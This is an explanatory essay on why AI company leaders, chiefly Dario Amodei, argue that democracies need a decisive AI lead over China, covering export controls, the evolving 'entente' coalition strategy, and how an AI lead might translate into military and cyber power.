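# Why AI company leaders say democracies need a decisive lead in AI

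## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Since 2024, the heads of several leading AI companies have argued publicly that democracies, led by the United States, must stay ahead of autocracies, chiefly China, in artificial intelligence. They expect AI to determine within years which states hold military and cyber power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the fullest case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

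He used the comparison to a battlefield rout to argue for a coalition of democracies whose members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. He wanted the United States to widen and tighten its existing limits on selling these goods to China, and he called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. He did not propose a war in the passage. Because the comparison is so different from the policy, it helps to clarify the terms first.

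### Companies, chips and months

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could build models at or near the frontier.

Amodei says all of them are trying to build what he calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works by itself for hours, days or weeks on a task, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He put the country's population at ten million on the podcast, 50 million in January 2026 and 100 million that June, when he assigned ten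 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He offered these figures as illustrations.

The main limit on progress is compute, the processing power, mostly from advanced chips, that companies use to train and run models. Training with more compute steadily improves results across a wide range of tasks, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei illustrated this with round figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

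A good idea can lower the cost of training at every level of performance. One that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the model that solves 40% of the tasks from $10 million to $5 million. But companies still spend the $10 million, or more, to get a better model. For $10 million, they would get one that solves about 46% of the tasks, if the line between Amodei's figures is smooth. That is why Amodei thinks cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, adds that finding such ideas also takes compute, because researchers find them by running experiments.

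In this debate, a lead is the number of months by which one country's best models precede equally capable models in another. When DeepSeek released its V3 model at the end of 2024, Amodei judged it close to American models seven to ten months older, which implies a lead of roughly that length. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months", called such estimates uncertain, and hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, an ability that American models gained in 2028 would reach Chinese models only in 2029 or 2030. A year's lead matters more the faster models improve. If progress is slow, the country that is a year behind has slightly worse products, but if progress is very fast, it could lack a weapon that the other country has.

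Measuring a lead in months also leaves out a good deal. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities a lead covers, by how much and for how long. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its own paper. Besides model quality, the company counts how quickly a country puts models to use, how much of the world runs on its technology, and how well its politics withstand the economic upheaval. It thinks a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. It also dislikes the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good.

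Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or remote computing power to named countries. Their details matter because chip designers make products that only just comply. Amodei said on the podcast that the American rules of 2022 capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The H800 chip complied because its connections were slower, and Chinese buyers got it legally until Washington closed this loophole in 2023. He also expected some smuggling to succeed, since smugglers can hide a trade in tens of thousands of chips, worth about $1 billion, though hiding a trade in millions of chips, worth tens of billions, is much harder.

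Renting chips is another way around the restrictions. In May 2026 Anthropic complained that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close that gap in January, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic wrote.

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up rather than slowing it down, because they push its engineers to do more with fewer chips. It came out in the same week as Amodei's DeepSeek essay.

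Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy abilities that someone else paid to develop. A company puts a very large number of questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Amodei was more reserved in February 2025, when he said he could not tell whether reports that DeepSeek had copied an OpenAI model were accurate. Distillation can shorten a lead even if no chips cross a border, though Anthropic believes the copier still needs a certain minimum of compute to do it well.

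### What an advantage could do

The military side of the argument also depends on the idea of a nuclear deterrent, which is a state's assured ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, even after being hit first. Suppose one state could destroy nine tenths of another's warheads in a surprise attack. If the rest are on submarines it cannot find, the attacker must still expect to lose cities, which gives it a strong reason to hold back. The defender therefore needs weapons that survive, a way for its leaders to learn of the attack and order retaliation, crews who will carry out that order, and an enemy who believes that all of these are in place.

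An "advantage" in AI can mean the ability to deter an attack, to win a war, or to take away a rival's power to retaliate. People easily switch between these meanings, even though they are very different.

To deter an attack, a country only has to convince its rival that attacking isn't worthwhile, which small states manage against large ones. To win a war, it has to defeat the other side's forces. It has a decisive advantage if it is so superior that the rival could not successfully resist. Even that falls short of the ability to carry out a disarming strike, an attack that removes a rival's ability to retaliate, including with nuclear weapons. For example, the United States could very probably defeat North Korea's army, but no American president can be sure of destroying every North Korean nuclear weapon before one is launched.

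Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen is about winning a war, but it doesn't address how a war with China would go, since China has nuclear missiles and could destroy the winner's cities even while losing. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic instead imagines an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei described the aim as keeping authoritarian countries from military dominance, which leaves open how large an advantage democracies need.

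Other phrases are more ambiguous. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), quotes Amodei as calling China "militarily existential" in his September 2026 essay. On its own, that phrase could equally refer to the fear of losing a war or of losing the means to retaliate.

### Five strengths of claim

Claims about what a lead is for, or what it could do, run from mild to extreme. An imaginary speaker might put the five main strengths like this:

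1. Stay ahead: "Our AI models should be better than theirs."
2. A lead wins wars: "If our AI is far enough ahead, our forces will beat theirs."
3. A lead defeats any cyber defence: "With the best AI we could break into any computer they have, whatever they did to protect it."
4. A lead may undo a nuclear deterrent: "With the best AI we might be able to stop them from answering an attack with nuclear weapons."
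5. Democracies should use it to disarm rivals: "Once we can take away their power to retaliate, we should do it."

A person can hold one of these views without holding the next. Many reasons for wanting a lead have nothing to do with winning a war. On ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its own systems safe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a July 2024 op-ed that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, and would use the technology to spy on their citizens or build new cyberweapons (quoted in Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). It is also possible to want a lead without wanting to go as fast as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities in a way that he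 thought would preserve the American lead.

Winning wars also does not require breaking every defence. An army could prevail with better drones and better plans even if it could not break into the enemy's best-guarded networks. Being able to break into any computer would not by itself undo a nuclear deterrent, because much of a deterrent, such as a submarine hidden under the ocean or an officer with orders, is not a computer. Conversely, an AI that could find submarines would threaten a deterrent without defeating any cyber defence. The scale ranks claims by how much would follow if they were true, and a higher claim does not depend on the one below it.

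The last step, from "may undo a nuclear deterrent" to "should disarm rivals", differs from the others because it moves from a prediction to a proposal. A person can believe the prediction and conclude instead that every nuclear power should protect its arsenal better, or that nobody should build such an AI. It also matters whose lead the speaker has in mind. When Amodei doubted in January 2026 that a nuclear deterrent would hold against powerful AI, he was discussing an attack on a country that relies on one, not proposing that the country attack first.

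The claim is also hedged. The sentence about the Marines contains "could be the equivalent", which is weaker than "would be", and the whole passage depends on AI becoming something like a country of geniuses.

A mild claim can still be criticized for its consequences. A critic may argue that policies defended with the first, milder claim would in practice make the fourth come true, and that rivals would react to the capability whatever its owners intended. This is a serious objection, but the critic has to show that those consequences would follow, and the objection does not turn the milder claim into a stronger one.

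### The main texts

- 25 July 2024: Sam Altman, "Who will control the future of AI?" Op-ed in *The Washington Post*, for American policymakers and the general public.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Essay on his own website, for general readers.
- January 2025: Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, on chip exports to China. Op-ed, for American policymakers.
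- 29 January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Essay, for policymakers and readers following the news about DeepSeek.
- 5 February 2025: Amodei on ChinaTalk, with the host Jordan Schneider. Podcast interview, for listeners interested in China and technology policy.
- March 2025: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separately, on the planned US AI Action Plan. Filings to the White House.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Essay, for policymakers and the general public.
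- 14 May 2026: Anthropic, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. Company policy paper, for American policymakers.
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Essay, mainly for American policymakers.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Essay, for other AI companies and for governments.

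## What is the entente strategy, and how has it changed?

The entente strategy is Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI, keep its rivals from catching up, and draw other countries in by sharing the benefits. He set it out in October 2024 and developed it in three later essays. In all four, he supports denying advanced chips to rivals. The rest of the strategy has changed considerably, and in September 2026 he opposed one of its original steps.

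### The plan of October 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and science, but its fourth section covers strategy. Amodei expected AI to relieve disease and poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. He thought it could help either side in a conflict, and that better propaganda and surveillance would especially help autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrived, both to stop authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

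The plan itself takes up one paragraph, which comes down to six steps:

1. Secure the coalition's own supply chain for AI.
2. Scale up AI quickly.
3. Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. Use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. Offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries, which in return support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
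6. Isolate the worst adversaries as the coalition grows, until they are better off accepting the same bargain.

A government that joins the coalition gets the new medicines and the economic growth but gives up competing with the democracies. If it stays out, it gets neither benefit and faces a stronger opponent. Each country that joins makes staying out worse, because the holdouts have one fewer potential partner. The plan can succeed without a war, but only if the holdouts believe they would lose one. That puts the plan at strength 2 (a lead that wins wars) on the five-point scale of claims.

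Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons with it. The precedent is not entirely reassuring, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Amodei wrote of distributing "benefits", which would carry less of this risk if the coalition shared cures discovered by AI rather than the chips.

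He also suggested that democracies could use their better AI inside autocracies, to counter hostile propaganda and to offer information and AI services that no autocrat could block or monitor. He imagined dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The commentary *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* identified the new part of the strategy as the combination of first using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing and then using the same technology to defeat their censorship.

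That makes the bargain harder for rulers to accept. Joining the coalition might make a country much better off but its rulers worse off, because they would be letting in tools that could help their citizens remove them. In his sixth step, Amodei writes of adversaries being better off, without separating the rulers' interests from their country's.

He thought that if everything went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. He called the plan his "current guess" and said it would be very difficult to achieve.

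### Where the word "entente" comes from

An entente is an understanding between states, such as the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. He wrote in a footnote that the paper laid out roughly the strategy he was describing. The footnote still listed the paper as forthcoming in September 2026, and RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title.

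Critics have made RAND's link to the strategy sound firmer. In *The Hopium Wars*, an attack on the strategy, the MIT physicist Tegmark (2024) wrote that Amodei and the RAND Corporation "call it the 'entente'". The public evidence for RAND's part seems to be Amodei's footnote, and one unpublished paper would not make the strategy RAND's policy. RAND has since published quite different advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), whatever course its development takes. They state that their strategy is not one for winning the race.

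Tegmark quotes Amodei's paragraph accurately but leaves out the words just before the quotation, "My current guess at the best way to do this", which makes the plan look more settled than it was. He also reads "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI. Amodei didn't use the word "racing" there, but the reading is natural because a coalition can gain a clear advantage over advancing rivals only by moving faster or slowing them down.

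Amodei seems to have little attachment to the name "entente". He did not use it in the DeepSeek essay or in the June 2026 essay, which refers to "the US and its allies" and a "coalition".

### One AI power or two

By January 2025, the argument for the strategy had come to focus on chips. In *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, Amodei and Matt Pottinger told the incoming administration that it had the chance to establish "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Three weeks later, after DeepSeek's cheap models had led many people to ask whether export controls still made sense, Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

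Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, but he considered it an open question whether China would.

If China got enough advanced AI chips, the world would be bipolar, with both the United States and China having powerful AI. Amodei did not expect that balance to last. Even if its AI were no better than America's, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a very large industrial base. It might then take a commanding lead in everything.

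Amodei wrote that if China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, so the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems.

He did not work through the mechanism, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could operate. If the ability of the best models doubles once a year, a country that is 12 months ahead has models twice as good as its rival's. If AI then speeds up research so much that ability doubles every three months, after a year at that pace the same 12-month lead makes the leader's models 16 times as good.

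This alone doesn't make the advantage last, though. If the rival has the same chips and equally good researchers, it goes through the same acceleration a year later and catches up once progress levels off. To keep its advantage, the leader must either do something decisive while the gap is wide or keep its rival short of what it needs, which is what export controls are meant to do. Amodei called well-enforced controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

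Amodei came to expect more from this feedback loop. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI would probably be used to build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, and warned of a "runaway advantage" for whichever country led. If he was right in 2024, a short lead gives a country much less of an advantage than he came to believe.

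The DeepSeek essay has the narrowest aim of the four, which is to prevent military dominance. Amodei wrote in a footnote that authoritarian countries should still share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. But the offer of these benefits, which had been half of the bargain three months earlier, played almost no part in the essay's argument.

### Arming democracies, within limits

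Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the risks of AI, as a counterpart to his hopeful 2024 essay. The four tools of autocracy that worried him most were fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and an AI strategist he called a "virtual Bismarck". He ranked those who might misuse these tools, with the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, other non-democratic countries with large datacenters third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

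Amodei recommended selling China no chips, chip-making tools or datacenters. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He thought China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that those years would probably determine who got powerful AI first.

He also wanted democracies to equip their armed forces and intelligence services with AI. "At some level", he wrote, the only way to respond to autocratic threats is to "match and outclass them militarily". Intelligence services could use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He argued that if the United States and its allies became predominant in powerful AI, they could defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit those governments' use of AI for repression.

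In 2024, the strategy relied on dissidents with uncensored information to put pressure on autocracies from within. The later version added spies. Amodei did not specify what they should do, and his wording could cover anything from leaking evidence of corruption to sabotage.

He also had a new reason for thinking that equality between the two sides would not be enough. The year before, he had feared that China would turn equal AI into greater military strength. Now he pointed out that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government could repress its own people more or less permanently, because the people would have no powerful AI to resist with. A balance of power that might keep Americans safe from China would not protect Chinese people from this repression.

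The most important addition was limits on how democracies use AI. Amodei argued that they should use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He reasoned that democracies are partly protected because a government needs many people to carry out any large abuse of power, and some of them may refuse. An army of drones, however, might need only a handful of operators.

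Amodei treated domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He thought existing American law might not rule out mass surveillance, since recording everything people say to one another in public would probably be constitutional. Until recently such recordings would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have listened to them all. With AI, a government could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei said he would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

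He drew no such line against autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need them for defence. Instead, he wanted them closely scrutinised and controlled by more than a few people. The rule is therefore much clearer about what a democracy may do to its own citizens than about what it may do abroad. For example, it forbids the US government to track every American's opinions, but it does not settle whether American intelligence may do the same to people in Russia.

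Amodei also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thought should count as crimes against humanity. He mentioned a stronger view, that autocracy may become an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He called this a possible position and did not clearly adopt it. The Chinese government would still have reason to notice it, because under that view no change in its conduct would make it acceptable.

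The essay also added to the strategy an idea he had raised on ChinaTalk, using part of a lead to work on safety. It argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies the "buffer" of time they needed. In a footnote he added that he did not think a buffer of more than a few years was possible, because over a longer period China would build its own chips. So chip controls alone cannot give democracies a lasting advantage, which would have to come from what they do in those few years.

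### The coalition's terms

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) is the closest the four essays come to a draft treaty. Amodei proposed that members of the coalition:

- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, and work together to deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules and policing against biological, cyber and other dangers from AI;
- spread AI's economic and medical benefits, for instance by aligning how they approve new drugs;
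- defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, by producing enough cyberdefences, drones and secure compute and by sharing intelligence;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- help one another through any employment crisis that AI causes.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join. If not, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed committed to repression.

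These terms look easier to meet than those of 2024, which required countries to support a strategy to promote democracy. Countries now have to renounce a particular kind of repression, which a monarchy with no elections might seem able to do.

Amodei's proposed safeguards may keep out most countries that are not already fairly democratic, because a state without independent courts could hardly provide them. He wanted courts, legislatures and senior human officials to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge or a legal panel holding an off switch, and he wanted a ban on using such weapons at home. He also wanted anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own in that case. He proposed these rules for the United States and asked other members of the entente for "similar" ones.

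The United States would not yet qualify either. Amodei noted that current American law lets the government buy personal data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wanted that loophole closed. If the coalition applied its standards evenly, the United States would have to change its own laws before it could ask others to do the same. Amodei did not say who would judge whether a member met the standards, or what would happen to one that stopped meeting them.

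### What has changed

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Democracies set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and rivals eventually accept them | No military dominance for authoritarian states | No AI-enabled tyranny, abroad or at home | A coalition that builds AI by common values and ideally includes everyone |
| **Means** | Chip denial, fast scaling, military superiority, shared benefits | Export controls | Chip denial, AI for armies and intelligence services, an international taboo | Shared supply chain, chip denial, mutual defence, shared benefits |
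| **China** | Not named in the plan, which speaks of "adversaries" | The rival whose supply of chips decides the outcome | The most dangerous potential abuser of AI | A target of export controls that could in principle join |
| **Limits on democracies** | None in the plan | None | No domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda; caution with autonomous weapons | Specific legal safeguards, also required of members |

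Amodei's treatment of China hardened the most. When he set out the plan in 2024, he mentioned China mainly as a country that free trade had failed to liberalise. By January 2026 he was writing of an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead. He added that he felt no animus towards China and admired its people, whom he expected to suffer most from the party's use of AI. Some of the change comes from the later essay being about AI's dangers, while the earlier one was about its hopes. But the proposal to use intelligence services against autocracies from within changes the strategy itself.

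The "stick" of military superiority became less prominent. In June 2026 Amodei listed "mutual defense" in its place, but he still expected AI to be the dominant source of military power, and an alliance with far better weapons would still have military superiority. The limits on democracies are a substantive change. In 2024 he trusted democracies with the strongest AI in the world and discussed how it might improve their courts and public services, but by 2026 he ranked them second among the possible abusers of AI.

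The strategy's position on speed has changed the most. "Scaling quickly" was one of its original steps, and as late as January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if all the companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He allowed only for a "slight moderation", made possible by the buffer that democracies' lead gives them.

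In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer and work on its risks needed time to keep up. A letter writer in The Straits Times took the essay to mean that working with China would give the United States and its allies time to make AI safe.

Amodei had not changed his view of who should be ahead. Bauschard noted that the same essay still treated a Chinese lead as a grave danger, and *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reported that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". The two positions are compatible only if the chip controls work and the lead is long enough to give up some of it.

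## How is a lead in AI supposed to become military and cyber power?

Amodei and Anthropic describe four ways better AI models could strengthen a country's armed forces. AI could supply enormous amounts of expert labour, control armies of drones, help build even better AI, and reach the battlefield within weeks. They argue separately that when breaking into computers, a model can do much of the damage without any new hardware.

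### Expert labour in bulk

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country of geniuses would speed up a nation's economy and science, and would probably also help it control drone swarms and analyse intelligence. In his June 2026 illustration, he assigned ten million AI workers each to strategy, intelligence and two other military jobs. At ten times human speed, the low end of his range, each group would do 100 million years of expert work in a year.

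How much a country gains from this depends on the job. Intelligence analysis is easy to split among many workers, because each can read an intercepted message without waiting for the others. Strategy is harder to split, because a country fights a war with one plan at a time. More strategists can compare more plans, but the ten-millionth probably adds very little. In 2024, Amodei suggested asking more generally about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence. He gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes.

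The number of workers also depends on chips, since every running copy of a model uses compute. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the compute, that country can run roughly ten times as many workers. Measuring a lead in months leaves out this advantage, which could remain after a rival catches up in model quality.

### Drone armies

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could be "an unbeatable army". Powerful AI would steer each drone locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate the swarm worldwide. AI researchers would make the drones quicker to build, more manoeuvrable and harder to jam. He added in a footnote that fully autonomous weapons were coming but were "not here today".

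Amodei argues that even if the other side builds its own drones, it could not match the leader's in quality or quantity without comparably powerful AI. He is probably right about quality, because much of a drone's ability to find targets and work with other drones comes from software, which a country can copy onto every drone it owns at almost no cost.

It is more doubtful that a lead in AI would give a country more drones. Drones need motors, batteries and explosives, and a country with many factories can build large numbers of mediocre drones. Amodei counted China's industrial base among its strengths in his DeepSeek essay. An American lead in AI would produce a larger drone force only if AI could expand American production faster than China could expand its own with weaker AI.

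A government also needs the companies that own the models to cooperate. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei explained why Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (The Singju Post, 2026). President Trump had just ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Ma, 2026). A country can therefore lead the world in AI while its military has no access to one of the country's best models.

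### AI that builds better AI

The more AI speeds up AI research, the faster it could widen its owner's lead. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were speeding up progress by perhaps 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why, then, the leading companies kept changing places every few months. Amodei replied that the effect had until recently been too small to matter but was "gradually growing".

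His figures allow a rough estimate of how fast a lead would grow. Suppose a rival is six months behind, so its AI gives it only the earlier 5% speed-up, and the two countries would otherwise advance equally fast. The leader would gain only 1.2 to 1.8 months' worth of ordinary progress on its rival each year. If the leader's speed-up rose to 100% and the rival's to 40%, the gain would be about seven months a year.

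Some evidence suggests that the effect is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

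In another experiment, a team of Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

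Anthropic still finds its staff much better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Amodei referred Patel to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a 100-day project ten times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. However fast the AI becomes, the project will never take less than ten days. Shortages of chips or electricity could hold up research in the same way.

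Rivals can also benefit from this acceleration. Amodei admitted to Patel that Anthropic was not perfectly good at stopping other companies from using its models in their own work. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using American models to speed up their research. Chip controls alone would not prevent this, because when a company sells its best model to the public, rivals can use it to catch up.

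### From the laboratory to the field

In the same paper, Anthropic wrote that a regime with a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". It was referring to the Chinese military, which it said was already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Anthropic gave no comparable estimate for American forces.

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum required AI suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum was the department's third such AI strategy in about four years.

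Thirty days is believable for a chatbot, since the department had already given its staff a version of Google's Gemini through a website, GenAI.mil. It is much less so for a new drone, or for a command system that needs data from across the armed forces. "Too much of our data is stranded," said Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the January memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered the services to maintain catalogues of their data, which a May 2021 memorandum had already told them to do.

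Such delays can cancel out a lead. The time for which only the leader has a new capability in service is:

**period of sole use = lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time**

The table applies this to some invented cases, with all times in months.

| Case | Lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Period of sole use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, short lead | 6 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
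| Weapon, long lead | 24 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Weapon, very short lead | 3 | 18 | 12 | −3 |
| Software, short lead | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

In the first case, the leader gets the model at the start and the weapon in month 18. Its rival gets an equally good model in month 6 but needs only a year to field the weapon, so both have the weapon in month 18. If the lead in AI were only three months, the rival would have the weapon first.

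In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, too, the balance of power shifts towards China because China makes better use of slightly weaker models.

By the same arithmetic, cutting the leader's fielding time from 18 months to six has the same effect as adding a year to its lead. One way to do this is to design weapons so that an army can install a new AI model in an old drone. The January memorandum called for systems whose parts the military could replace at commercial speed. But China can do the same, and either side can build its drones before it has the model that will fly them.

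### Breaking into any computer

Two statements about cyberattacks in Amodei's January 2026 essay seem to conflict. On misuse by individuals and small groups, he wrote that attack and defence might be easier to balance in cyber than in biology, with at least some hope that defence could keep up. On surveillance, he wrote that sufficiently powerful AI could "likely" be used to compromise any computer system in the world.

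He reconciles them in footnote 30, arguing that other countries will not be able to defend themselves against a country with the most powerful AI, even if the technology itself favours neither attack nor defence. Similarly, White has only a small advantage in chess between equal players, but a grandmaster will beat a beginner with either colour.

This is because attackers and defenders largely look for the same flaws in a program, attackers to get in and defenders to fix them. Suppose a program has 100 such flaws, and both sides have AI that can find the same 90. If the defender fixes all 90 first, the attacker cannot get in, even though ten flaws remain. But if the attacker has a better AI that can find those 90 and five more, the attacker can get in through any one of the five.

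A lead of a given length now gives a bigger advantage in cyber because progress has sped up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank paper, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. At the old rate, a 12-month lead would make the leader's AI nearly three times as capable as its rival's. At the new rate, a 12-month lead would make it eight times as capable and a 24-month lead 64 times, but nobody knows how large the difference must be before every defence fails.

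Equal AI may not be enough for the defender, who, after finding a flaw, still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. After Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first weeks of use, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had become fixing flaws rather than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes the usual practice of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months as fundamentally broken. An attacker with the same AI could break in while the defender was still installing the fix, so for now Amodei's hope for a balance between equals looks optimistic.

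Defenders have some advantages too. A software company can run AI on its own source code before it releases a program, while an attacker may see only the finished product. A government can keep its most sensitive machines off the internet, which would force an attacker to get a person or an infected device into the building.

The leading country also loses some of its means of attack when it improves its own defences. Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. When an American company fixes such a flaw, any Chinese computer that installs the update is safer too. An American intelligence agency that wanted to keep using the flaw would have to leave American computers exposed to it.

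Researchers outside the companies are less certain than Amodei about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of AI and cyber conflict, warned that AI might disproportionately help attackers, but judged that the net advantage was "not predetermined" and that decisions about research and deployment could influence it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes in the balance as significant and difficult to measure.

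Amodei told Patel, more cautiously, that at a certain level of AI "maybe you have offensive cyber dominance", which would make every computer system transparent to you unless the other side had "an equivalent defense".

### What intelligence cannot hurry

A good test of these mechanisms is Amodei's own list, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, of five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. He applied the list mainly to biology and medicine, but it also applies to war.

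The main limit on factories and weapons is how fast work can be done in the physical world. Even if AI can design a better missile in a day, engineers still have to build the production line, obtain the materials and fire test missiles, often one at a time because each test changes the next design. Physics also limits how far a drone can fly on one battery.

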